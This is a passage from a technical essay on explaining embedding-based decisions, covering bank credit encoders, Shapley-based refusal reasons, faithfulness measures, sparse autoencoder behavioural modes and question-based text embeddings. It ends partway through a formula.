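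Nubank's encoder treats a transaction history more like a text. Each transaction becomes a token for money in or out, a token for one of 21 amount brackets, and tokens for the month, day and weekday, followed by the words of its description. The network learns to predict the next token, as a language model does, and its output at the last token is the vector that represents the customer. A transaction takes 14 tokens on average and the input holds at most 2,048, so the vector covers roughly 146 transactions. In the full system, called nuFormer, Nubank trains the encoder further alongside a second network that processes hand-made features.

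### What the gains are measured against

On credit scoring, the largest fine-tuned PRAGMA had a ROC-AUC 12.4% higher than a model built for that task alone, and a PR-AUC 130.2% higher. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. PR-AUC depends more on what share of the people flagged as risky really default, and tends to be low when defaults are rare. Revolut publishes only relative changes, for commercial reasons, so the PR-AUC gain could be a rise from 0.10 to 0.23 or from 0.30 to 0.69. The result is good evidence that the encoder beats one model at Revolut, but Ostroukhov and colleagues don't describe that model's features, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain better hand-made features could have achieved.

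Fine-tuning raised PR-AUC by 10.3% over a linear model on the frozen vectors. This implies that the frozen vectors alone beat the baseline by about 109%, so a bank could keep most of the gain with a linear downstream model, which is the easiest kind to explain.

Nubank gives more detail about its baseline, a set of decision trees trained on 291 hand-made features. Some summarise transactions, while others, such as credit bureau scores, come from elsewhere. The task was to predict whether a customer would take up and use a product after the bank contacted them about it. With 203 million training examples, nuFormer improved the AUC by 1.25%, equivalent to a rise from 0.800 to 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the typical gain from a model launch that matters to the business. After deployment, the model reduced customer departures by 4.4% relative to the baseline.

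The nuFormer result comes from using the vector and the hand-made features together. But Braithwaite and colleagues say that, in practice, they can remove most of the hand-made transaction features without any loss in performance. This gives engineers fewer features to maintain. For a lender, it would also remove the inputs that are easiest to cite in a refusal notice.

PRAGMA scored 47.1% lower than its baseline at detecting money laundering, on a measure that favours precision. The baseline used features that link customers to one another, whereas PRAGMA encodes each customer's history in isolation.

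Neither paper offers a method for explaining an individual prediction, such as why a bank refused a particular person. They only measure how accuracy changes when a type of input is added or removed, which can help a developer choose data. In the smallest PRAGMA, including the profile raised PR-AUC for credit by 31.8%. In the medium version, using a pretrained text encoder for the free text raised it by 16.1%, which suggests that payment descriptions contain a good deal of information about credit risk. At Nubank, two sources of transactions produced a better result than three, because the third source crowded more useful transactions out of the limited input.

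PRAGMA's range of inputs makes this gap a bigger problem. If a customer's activity in the app was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender would probably have to say so, which it can't do unless it knows that the activity was a reason.

### One refusal, three sets of reasons

Suppose a bank refuses Marta a credit card. Her account shows overdraft fees, repayments to payday lenders and wages that arrive on irregular dates. An encoder turns this history into a vector, and a linear model turns the vector into the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)). Her log-odds are 3 higher than those of a reference applicant who only just passed, and the bank has to explain that difference.

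The bank could start by dividing the gap among the coordinates of the vector. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to do this for ordinary credit features at the US bank Wells Fargo. Their method, Baseline Shapley, switches the features one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the score and averages the changes over every possible order of switching. With two features, the contribution of the first is:

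E₁ = ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)] + ½[f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]

Here x is the refused applicant, r is the reference and f is the score. The contributions always add up to the gap, f(x) − f(r). For a linear model the order makes no difference, and each contribution is the weight times the difference, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

The bank can apply the method to the coordinates of Marta's vector and claim to have accounted for the whole gap. But it still can't tell her what any coordinate represents, and the ranking of the coordinates still depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

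A second approach is to change the transactions, encode the history again and see how the score moves. Suppose the bank gets these results:

| Edited history | Gap from the reference |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.0 |
| Overdrafts removed | 2.5 |
| Payday loans removed | 2.5 |
| Both removed | 0 |

Either sign of financial trouble alone produces most of the gap, so removing just one has an effect of only 0.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 1.5 to each because it also counts the effect of removing one when the other is already gone. Both calculations are correct, but they support different statements. The bank can truthfully tell Marta that the overdrafts and the loans together account for the gap, but not that avoiding overdrafts would have got her the card.

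Working with transactions also leads back to entries that Marta can check. Some claims about transactions are certain. For example, a transaction too old to fit in the encoder's input can't have affected the vector. But the bank has to edit the same history that it scored. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that PRAGMA may score a customer before the latest events have arrived. They found that dropping these events lowered overall credit accuracy by at most 0.9%, but that figure doesn't show whether any particular applicant would have received a different decision. If the bank rebuilds Marta's vector a week later from her complete record, it may be explaining a different vector from the one it used to score her.

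Masking events instead of deleting them may avoid unrealistic edited histories, because PRAGMA's encoder learned from histories with masked events. But a downstream model fitted only to vectors from complete histories was not trained on the vectors that masking produces.

The third approach is to build a second model on features with names, such as overdraft count and regularity of income. If the bank trains this model to imitate the first, its reasons are easy to read. Suppose it agrees with the original on 95% of applicants, including Marta, and its main reason for her score is irregular wages. The bank then moves her wages to regular dates and encodes her history again, and the original score falls by only 0.1. The second model passes the decision agreement test for Marta but fails the intervention test, because the irregular wages that explain its score have almost nothing to do with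 the bank's refusal.

Training the second model on actual defaults causes a different problem, because evidence that overdrafts predict default wouldn't show that Marta's overdrafts raised her score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much evidence about default one characteristic adds to the rest of a credit record. In their example, applicants with otherwise similar records have a 10% chance of default, and learning an applicant's card balance and limit raises it to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which is 0.81 on the log scale. This figure is useful for judging risk, but Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for refusal, because a model can give a characteristic a large weight even when the rest of the record already contains most of the same information.

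The bank could avoid these mismatches by using the second model to make the decision. Its reasons would then concern factors that it actually scored, though it would still need a method such as Baseline Shapley if the features interact. The bank would lose whatever accuracy the vector added. Judging by Nubank's figures, this loss can be modest when the hand-made features are already good, although Nubank was recommending products, not lending. The loss appears much larger for credit in Revolut's figures, but outsiders can't assess the baseline Revolut used.

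Even with good features, the reasons also depend on the comparison group. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had recently been seriously late with a payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, the late payment contributed most to the gap. Revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was applicants who had passed with more similar payment histories and who used 27% of their credit on average. A bank could therefore change the first reason on a notice by changing the comparison group, with the same applicant and model and no arithmetical error.

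### When measures of faithfulness disagree

If the bank has several sets of reasons for the same refusal, it might want to measure which is the most faithful, but there are many ways to do so. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight measures, all for explanations that either give each input feature an importance score or name a set of important features.

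They show that each measure makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The eight measures then fall into three groups:

- Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the importance scores match the changes in the model's score when the features change.
- Comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI test whether the score changes when someone removes or disturbs the features that the explanation picks out.
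- Sufficiency, insertion AUC and PGU test whether those features are enough to support the score, or whether it stays put when the other features change.

Marta's refusal shows how two of them can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose the bank gives overdrafts as its only reason. If it keeps the overdrafts and removes the loans, 2.5 of the gap of 3 remains, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. If it removes the overdrafts and keeps the loans, the gap falls by only 0.5, so it does badly on comprehensiveness.

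Shanklin and colleagues prove a more general point with a made-up model of four features. The model's score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations that each give every feature an importance score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two features from each explanation.

| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
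|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation is the best by infidelity, because its numbers exactly match the effects of removing single features. The second is the best by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. The model and all its scores are known, so there is no measurement error. The example proves that the measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real credit models.

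Shanklin and colleagues conclude that all explanations must be faithful, meaning accurate about the model, but that this requirement is incomplete. For example, "the principal reasons were overdrafts and loans" could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. The explanation's use has to determine which claim it makes before anyone can test it. This persuasively explains why the measures differ. It also means that a bank's high faithfulness score shows little unless the bank says which measure it used and why that measure suits a refusal notice.

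They apply this to the Wells Fargo method, which puts the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley contributions in the notice. They prove that this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. The method will therefore always pass that test, so a perfect result would not be independent evidence that it picks the right reasons.

They think the purpose of a notice fairly clearly favours a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but they illustrate their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

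Interactions between factors are harder to explain. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

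Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear important. Marta's overdrafts and loans come close to this. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, because neither the regulation nor the purposes of the notice settle it. A lender that uses an encoder would be wise to test combinations of transaction types as well as single types, and to word the reasons so that they don't go beyond what the tests showed.

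### Splitting a vector into behavioural modes

The bank might also try to find readable parts inside the vector. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) attempt this at Amazon with shopping and film data. A behavioural mode is a type of behaviour that many users share to different degrees, such as buying things for a dog or a new baby.

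Their argument begins with an embedding that averages the vectors of everything a user has bought. Suppose 70% of someone's purchases come from the mode "dog lover" and 30% from "new parent". If d₁ and d₂ are the average item vectors for the two modes, the user's vector will be close to 0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂. With many possible modes, of which each user has only a few, this becomes:

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

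where most of the weights w are zero. An SAE is a natural tool for finding the directions and the weights. The argument is exact, on average, for embeddings that average their items. For transformers it is only approximate, because the vector for one purchase depends on the others.

The argument also doesn't directly cover the two bank encoders, because it requires averaging over all the positions in a history. nuFormer takes its vector from the last token, and PRAGMA from one or two positions. Kozaczuk and colleagues suspect that modes also emerge in vectors from a single position, but they did not test this.

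To test recovery, they made up 75 modes and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary users, each with two to six modes. They then trained a transformer on the histories and an SAE on the transformer's vectors. For 73 of the 75 modes, the SAE's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the true one. The best older method recovered 59% of the modes.

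The weights for individual users were less accurate. The recovered weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true ones, although the best possible linear method would have reached only 0.78. In tests on averaged vectors, the SAE also tended to split one mode among several features. Merging similar features raised the typical correlation with the true mode from about 0.35 to 0.70. So the SAE was better at finding which modes exist than at measuring how strongly each applies to a given person, which is what a customer would want to know.

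The real data were the purchases of 5,027 American consumers and the film ratings of 6,040 people. A nearly linear method turned the purchases into vectors, and two transformers did the same for the film histories. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, leaving 7.5% of the variance unexplained for purchases and 3–4% for films.

A language model then named each feature. It received the histories of some users who activated the feature and some who didn't, and produced a name, a description and a confidence score. The method therefore requires the raw histories of at least some users. The names can also reflect the language model's way of describing things as much as they reflect the users. Among the five features that best distinguished the audience of *Jurassic Park* were "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster" and "1990s low-quality mainstream comedy", descriptions that a viewer might reject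 even if they recognised the films.

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the named features by using them to search for groups of people. A language model scored each feature's relevance to a request such as "new parents", and the system ranked users by how strongly they activated the relevant features. They checked the results against later purchases or a survey where people reported life events. The main measure was lift, which is how many times more often the right people appeared at the top of the ranking than they would by chance.

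For two life events, having a baby and moving home, the SAE had an average lift of 5.30, against 2.13 for a search that compared the request with a text-based summary of each user's purchases. For six kinds of purchase, the figures were 1.93 and 1.39. This is good evidence that many of the names are meaningful for groups, but much weaker evidence about individuals. If 4% of customers were new parents, a lift of 5.3 would mean that about 21% of the people at the top of the ranking were new parents. A bank that told everyone at the top of the ranking that its model had detected a new baby would be wrong about four times out of five.

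The film data also makes it less certain that the SAE found the true structure of the vectors. A simpler method, which ranked users by how close they were to cluster centres, worked about as well. Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that the clusters work because they approximate the same modes, and show that the SAE's features overlap less and cover more of the right people. They may be right, but a search could succeed whether the features are real modes or just a useful grouping of tastes.

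The experiments test reconstruction and, for groups, something close to whether the claims are true. They don't test whether the named features account for a downstream decision. To use this approach for Marta, a bank would have to lower a feature such as "payday borrower", check that her score falls as expected from the name, and confirm from her account that the name is true of her. It would also have to report how much of the gap lies in the residual.

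The same method could help a bank find information that it shouldn't use. On 14 self-reported demographic labels that were not used in training or naming, searching with SAE features did significantly better than searching with text summaries, which performed close to chance. The film vectors therefore contained some demographic information that nobody had deliberately put there. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that a company can detect and remove a sensitive feature once it has a name, but they warn that named features also make it easier for anyone who holds the vectors to look up private facts about people.

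### Profiles that people can edit

A recommender can also replace the user vector with a written profile that the user can edit, as Ramos and colleagues did in 2024. A profile might say that someone enjoys slow crime dramas and dislikes horror. If the recommender has no other information about the person, it represents them only by this text, and they can correct a false statement directly.

A recommender may not respond to a readable profile the way a reader would expect. Editing the profile is an intervention that tests this. If the user changes "dislikes horror" to "likes horror", more horror films should appear, while the crime dramas should mostly stay. A changed list isn't enough to show that the recommender responded to the new meaning, because one based on a language model may also react to rewording that keeps the meaning the same. A fair test would compare the effect of the edit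 with that of a paraphrase of the original profile, and would check that the recommendations moved in the direction the user asked for.

Letting people edit their written profiles suits recommendations because they know best what they would like to watch. A lender couldn't give Marta the same control, since every applicant would have a reason to delete "frequent overdrafts" even if it was true. She could still read her profile and dispute a statement in it, but the lender would have to check her correction against her transactions before scoring her again.

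## Text embeddings built from answers to yes/no questions

A language model can read a written profile in place of a user's vector, but a linear model needs numbers. A language model can produce readable numbers by answering a fixed list of yes/no questions about each text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The idea grew out of earlier attempts to make the vectors of single words readable.

### Readable word vectors

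Word2vec and GloVe, two popular encoders of the 2010s, give each word a dense vector, often of 300 numbers. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained an early relative of today's SAEs to turn these vectors into codes of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. They penalised errors in rebuilding the original vector, units that were active too often, and values other than 0 or 1.

For each dimension, crowdworkers saw the four words with the highest values and an intruder that scored low on it, and tried to pick out the intruder. They should be able to do this if the four words share a meaning, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. They found the intruder for 23% of the original GloVe dimensions and 68% of the SPINE ones. For word2vec, the figures were 26% and 75%. One SPINE dimension that was active for "internet" had the top words "wireless, telephone, cellular, cable, broadband".

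The codes kept most of the vectors' usefulness. Codes made from GloVe beat the original vectors on all six classification tasks, while those made from word2vec did better on three and worse on three. Both did worse at matching human ratings of how similar two words are. The dimensions had no names, so a reader had to guess each one's meaning from its top words.

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, started from the names. They borrowed a technique from psychology in which people rate a concept on scales between opposites, such as cold and hot. They took 1,468 pairs of antonyms and subtracted one word's vector from the other's to get a direction d for each pair. They then wrote each word's vector as a combination of these directions:

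word = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

The numbers x₁, x₂ and so on are the word's positions on the scales. The method needs no retraining, and Mathew and colleagues report performance comparable to that of the original vectors on tasks such as news classification and word similarity. The scales the method ranked as most distinctive for a word usually matched the ones people chose.

The positions are less readable than they look, because each one depends on which other scales are in the set. Suppose cold–hot has the direction (1, 0) and a word has the vector (1, 1). If the second scale is (0, 1), the word's position is 1 on both scales. If the second scale is (1, 1) instead, the word's position on cold–hot changes to 0, and its position on the second scale is 1.

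Both methods also work on single words. Averaging word vectors gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding, so a readable embedding of a whole text must account for word order and context.

### From questions to a linear model

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents QA-Emb, a method that builds text embeddings from a language model's answers to yes/no questions. A strong model such as GPT-4 first proposes questions that suit the task, and a language model then answers every question for every text. A selection step drops questions that add little, and a linear model learns to predict the outcome from the remaining answers.

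In principle, the method looks for the set of questions Q and the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖Y − θᵀv(X)‖ + λ‖θ‖

Here v(X) is the vector of answers for text X, Y is the outcome to predict, and the last term discourages large weights. There are too many possible questions to search, so Benara and colleagues have the language model propose questions and prune them with elastic net, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

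In a made-up example, a bank receives the message "The bank refunded my overdraft fee after I complained twice". A linear model scores the message, and the bank phones the customer if the score is above 1.

| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message mention money? | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Does the writer describe making a complaint? | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Did the writer get what they asked for? | Yes | −1.2 | −1.2 |
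| Does the message mention a member of staff? | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| Is the writer thinking of leaving the bank? | No | 2.0 | 0 |

The score is 0.5, so the bank doesn't phone. If the bank had refused the refund, the third answer would be no, the score would be 1.7 and the bank would phone. The bank can therefore correctly explain this decision by saying "We did not call because you got your refund", without translating a vector into words.

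### Predicting brain activity

Benara and colleagues developed QA-Emb with neuroscientists who study which parts of the brain respond to which kinds of meaning. Vectors from language models already predicted brain activity quite well, but their thousands of unlabelled numbers don't show what a brain region responds to. With readable features, a researcher can turn a hypothesis into a question, such as whether a sentence describes a place, and see where in the brain that question has a large weight.

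The data came from three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which recorded responses in about 100,000 small brain regions, or voxels, per person. For each word in a story, the embedded text was the ten words before it. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions from six prompts, some with instructions to use its knowledge of neuroscience and others with extracts from the stories. Two smaller language models answered the questions, and the researchers averaged their answers.

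The linear model also received delayed copies of the answers, because the fMRI signal lags behind the words. The researchers trained it on 79 or 82 stories per person and tested it on two others. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels.

QA-Emb reached an average correlation of 0.116. The readable baseline was Eng1000, a set of 985 features that neuroscientists built for this task from word co-occurrence statistics. Benara and colleagues report a 26% improvement over Eng1000, although the averages in another of their tables, 0.114 and 0.097, imply about 18%. QA-Emb scored 5% higher than the dense vectors of BERT, an older language model, and 7% lower than the best vectors from the larger LLaMA models. All the correlations are low, so the absolute differences are small.

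The method needed few questions, so a neuroscientist can read the whole model in a minute or two. For one of the three people, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000.

The weights also made sense. The question about descriptions of a physical setting had large weights in areas that earlier studies had linked to places, and the weights for the question about complex grammar matched the known language network. These patterns were similar in the two people whose responses the model predicted best. Earlier research doesn't clearly explain why a question about physical actions had large weights mainly on the right side of the brain. This could be a discovery, or the region could be responding to something that often accompanies physical action in stories.

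### Sharper questions and a cheaper way to answer them

QA-Emb's questions suit one task at a time, and each question requires another answer from a language model. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted one set of questions that would work for many tasks. They found that questions written from example texts alone tend to be generic, so the answer is "yes" for too many texts.

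To generate questions, their method, CQG-MBQA, first sorts 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters using AnglE, a dense encoder. For each cluster, a language model is given 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and writes ten questions that should get a yes for the first group and a no for all the others. In Sun and colleagues' example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from both sharks and giraffes. "Does it live in water?" would also get a yes for sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" would also get a yes for giraffes.

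A language model then answers each question for a few more texts. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it. After removing weak questions and near-duplicates, Sun and colleagues had 9,614 questions.

They estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551, or nearly 3 cents per article. Instead, they had it answer each question for only about 1,000 texts and trained a small network for each question on those answers. The networks take the text's AnglE embedding as input, so the dense encoder needs to run only once per text for all 10,000 questions. This brought the estimate down to $41, including the cost of the training answers.

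In QA-Emb, a language model reads the text and answers the questions. CQG-MBQA makes its saving by getting each answer from a slightly non-linear probe of a dense AnglE vector instead. The probes therefore cannot use anything that AnglE fails to encode, and a probe can get the right answer from information that is merely correlated with that answer.

### Similarity to anchor texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses 200 or 500 real texts as anchors instead of questions, and represents a new text by its cosine similarity to each anchor. It selects the anchors one at a time, keeping them far apart in a dense encoder's embedding space so that they cover a wide range of subjects.

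In one example, a paper title about recognising names in text has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on nearly the same subject, which is easy to understand. It also has a similarity of 0.53 to a title about detecting emotions in dialogue, but the reader has to guess what the two have in common. It could be language, machine learning or the style of academic titles. Its similarity to two titles about antennas is still 0.36 and 0.38, so the reader also needs to know how high the scores are for unrelated texts.

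Another reason for doubt is that each value in the LDIR vector is a linear function of the scaled dense embedding. If ê is the dense embedding scaled to length 1 and aⱼ is the scaled embedding of anchor j, their similarity is aⱼ·ê. Rotating the dense space doesn't change these similarities, which is an advantage over raw coordinates, but the choice of anchors is partly arbitrary. With 800 anchors, texts chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen to be far apart, which suggests that having enough anchors to cover the space matters more than their subjects.

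Wang and colleagues accept that LDIR is somewhat less interpretable, because relatedness to an anchor is less direct than an answer to a question. They also tried using four specialised encoders to split each similarity into grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference. On three sets of sentence pairs, this version averaged 61.4, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA and 81.4 for ordinary LDIR with 500 anchors.

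A similarity score can point a reader to a comparable text, which may be enough for someone browsing an archive, but it explains a decision poorly. A bank customer who learns that her record is 0.76 similar to another customer's still doesn't know which part of it counted against her.

### Questions at several levels of detail

Thousands of questions can be as hard to use as a dense vector, even if each one is clear. To explain why two sentences are similar, a user of CQG-MBQA would have to look at every question answered yes for both, an average of 449. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* by arranging the questions in four levels.

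They sort the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into about five, and repeat the split twice more. At each level, they write contrasting questions using Sun and colleagues' method. The questions become more specific as the clusters get smaller. There are 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

They then link each specific question to a general one at the level above. A language model turns both into statements, and a second model estimates the probability that the specific statement implies the general one. They choose the general question with the highest probability. The system can compare texts using the specific questions and show the reader only the general ones, which gives the reader less to examine without changing the comparison.

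But the reader now sees a summary of the features that produced the score, and the summary can be wrong. For many pairs of levels, just over two thirds of the specific questions implied their general counterpart, according to the same model that chose the links. In one example, a question about health or medical conditions links to one about "physical or anatomical concepts". For a text about depression, the correct answers could be yes to the first question but no to the second.

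### Scores on the same benchmark

The sentence similarity benchmark in the table below has seven sets of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the embeddings, multiplied by 100. All the substitutes use AnglE as their underlying encoder, so AnglE's score is the natural reference. The table omits SPINE, POLAR and the brain experiment because they have no comparable scores.

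| Embedding | Dimensions | Computation per text | Score | Gap to AnglE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | 1,024 | One encoder pass | 85.9 | – |
| QA-Emb questions with the cheap answerer | 10,654 | One encoder pass and a small network per question | 65.2 | 20.7 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | Same | 77.6 | 8.3 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt by Oda and colleagues | 16,419 | Same | 79.3 | 6.7 |
| Hierarchical questions, third level | 3,462 | Same | 78.8 | 7.2 |
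| Hierarchical questions, fourth level | 13,914 | Same | 79.3 | 6.7 |
| LDIR, 200 anchors | 200 | One encoder pass and a dot product per anchor | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors | 500 | Same | 82.8 | 3.1 |

The QA-Emb row puts the original method at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues wrote its questions with an adapted version of just one of the six prompts and had small networks answer them. The hierarchy doesn't score higher than the rebuilt CQG-MBQA, but its third level comes within half a point of it with about a fifth as many questions. LDIR has the smallest gap and the least readable features.

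The gaps are much larger in search, where a system has to find particular documents. On six search datasets, AnglE averaged 56.2 on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. LDIR with 500 anchors scored 46.7, the fourth level of the hierarchy 31.6 and CQG-MBQA 30.0. BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching method, scored 43.2, well above the question methods. It is also at least as readable as they are, because its features are words.

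### Wrong answers and missing questions

An explanation based on answers can be wrong because an answer is wrong. If the language model misreads the message about the overdraft fee and answers no to the third question, the score rises to 1.7, the bank phones the customer, and the explanation for the call is that she didn't get her refund. This explanation describes the linear model correctly, but it is false about the message.

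Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 datasets of yes/no questions. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for "Is the input about math research?". The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, and the models answered yes to most of them, apparently because of the numbers and notation.

Using a small model to answer the questions introduces additional errors. Benara and colleagues trained one to give all 674 answers in one pass, and it matched the original answers 88.5% of the time. The average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, since each prediction combines many answers and individual errors matter little. Predictions can therefore score well even when many of the answers are false.

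The small networks of CQG-MBQA agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of answers. Most of those answers were no, and when a network answered yes, GPT-4o-mini had also answered yes only 74% of the time. The networks answered yes to roughly 4% of the questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered no. At that rate, a text with 9,000 such questions would get about 360 false yeses. The rate may be lower on ordinary texts, because the test included many close cases, but GPT-4o-mini's answers can also be wrong.

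Choices that improve benchmark scores can also make more of the answers false. Each network produces a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Oda and colleagues got their best benchmark scores at around 0.3, which counts an answer as "yes" even when the network gives "no" a higher probability. They warn that too low a threshold may produce "yes" answers where a person would say "no". The extra "yes" answers apparently help the comparison by carrying information that the question's wording doesn't describe, which is a form of leakage.

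Missing questions are harder to notice than wrong answers. If the message had said "after I complained to the regulator" instead of "after I complained twice", all five answers and the score would stay the same, although a bank would probably want to treat the two messages differently. A dense encoder would give them different vectors. An SAE's residual shows how much it has missed, but a vector of answers has no residual, because nobody computed the part that the questions leave out.

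Yes/no answers can separate two texts only if at least one question has a different answer for each. This limit is more basic than the number of questions, since 29 answers already allow more than 500 million combinations. The methods for choosing questions can leave out ones that matter for unusual cases. Elastic net drops a question that rarely helps, even if it is decisive for a few people. CQG-MBQA generates its questions from clusters of AnglE vectors, so they are unlikely to cover a difference that those vectors barely reflect. Sun and colleagues found that sentence similarity scores levelled off at around 3,000 questions, while still well below the dense encoder's score.

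### Replacing a vector and explaining it

Even if a substitute's answers are all correct and it loses no accuracy, it might not explain the dense model it replaces. Suppose the bank already uses an equally accurate dense model to choose which customers to phone, and neither model selects the customer with the overdraft fee. The question model leaves her out because she got her refund, but the dense model may leave her out because her message is short, and short messages rarely needed a call in the past.

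For the same reason, QA-Emb's 5% lead over BERT doesn't show that BERT's vectors contain the answers to QA-Emb's questions, or that predictions from BERT depend on those answers. Benara and colleagues also compared the two models' accuracy region by region and found no major differences. This is closer to a decision agreement test, but two models can be equally accurate in a region and still make different errors. The work on CQG-MBQA, LDIR and the hierarchy likewise measures how well the substitutes perform, but not how often they lead to the same result as AnglE on a given case.

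These three methods compute their features from AnglE's vectors, but that alone does not make them explanations of AnglE. For the question methods, a correct yes shows at most that a small network could extract the answer from the vector. Testing whether AnglE's similarity scores or a downstream model's decisions depend on that information requires an intervention.

LDIR could go further if someone used it differently. Suppose an existing linear model scores the scaled dense vector with the weights w. One can write w as a combination of the anchor directions plus a remainder q, which splits the score into:

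w·ê = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + q·ê

Here each s is the similarity to an anchor and each u is its weight. This split would account for the original model's score, and the last term would show how much of it the anchors don't explain. Sparse decomposition of search embeddings works similarly but uses learned directions. Wang and colleagues don't attempt such a split, and it would still be vague because similarity scores are vague.

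Replacing dense embeddings with answers to yes/no questions makes sense when no decision made with a dense embedding needs explaining. The neuroscientists wanted to understand the brain, and BERT was only another way of predicting its activity. A lender still designing its system could also score the answers directly, provided it checks the answers behind each refusal against the applicant's documents. But if a lender has already used a dense embedding to refuse someone, it can't take its reasons for the refusal from a question model it built afterwards.

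## Search results matched by dense vectors

A dense search engine encodes its documents in advance, encodes each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. It can match "womb" to "uterus", which a keyword search would miss. But when a keyword search returns something odd, the searcher can see which words matched, whereas a dense engine provides only a cosine score, such as 0.83, which doesn't explain why it returned one document or left out a better one.

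Opitz and colleagues point out that such a score mixes several relationships between texts. Two texts can score highly because they mean the same thing, because they cover related subjects, because one is relevant to the other, or merely because they share words, and a searcher can't tell from the score which reason applies. Searchers also usually want to know why one document ranked above another, which they can't learn from scores of 0.83 and 0.81.

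### Pairs of words and groups of features

Their survey covers two kinds of explanation that suit this question. One divides the similarity among pairs of words, and the other among features.

Integrated Jacobians give each pair of tokens a share of the score. The method starts from an uninformative reference input, moves towards the real text in small steps, and adds up how the score responds to each pair along the way. For two sentences with a similarity of 0.618, the shares computed with 50 steps added up to the score with an error of 0.001.

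ColBERT, a search model from 2020, keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up those similarities to get the score, so each match's contribution is known. But each token's vector also includes information from the words around it. Opitz and colleagues warn that a match between two token vectors is therefore not the same as a match between the two words.

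Explaining a score by pairs of words also leaves the reader a lot of work. A ten-word query and a 200-word document have 2,000 pairs, and the reader has to work out what the pairs that contribute most to the score have in common. Splitting the score among features does some of this work in advance. S3BERT, one of the encoders in the survey, has separate blocks of numbers for aspects of meaning that its designers chose. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers of men lowering it. This approach requires retraining the encoder and knowing beforehand which aspects matter. An SAE learns its features from existing vectors and doesn't change the encoder.

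### Expanding the dot product

Let q be the query's vector and x the document's. An SAE writes each as a constant b, a few weighted directions and a residual:

q = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + r

x = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + s

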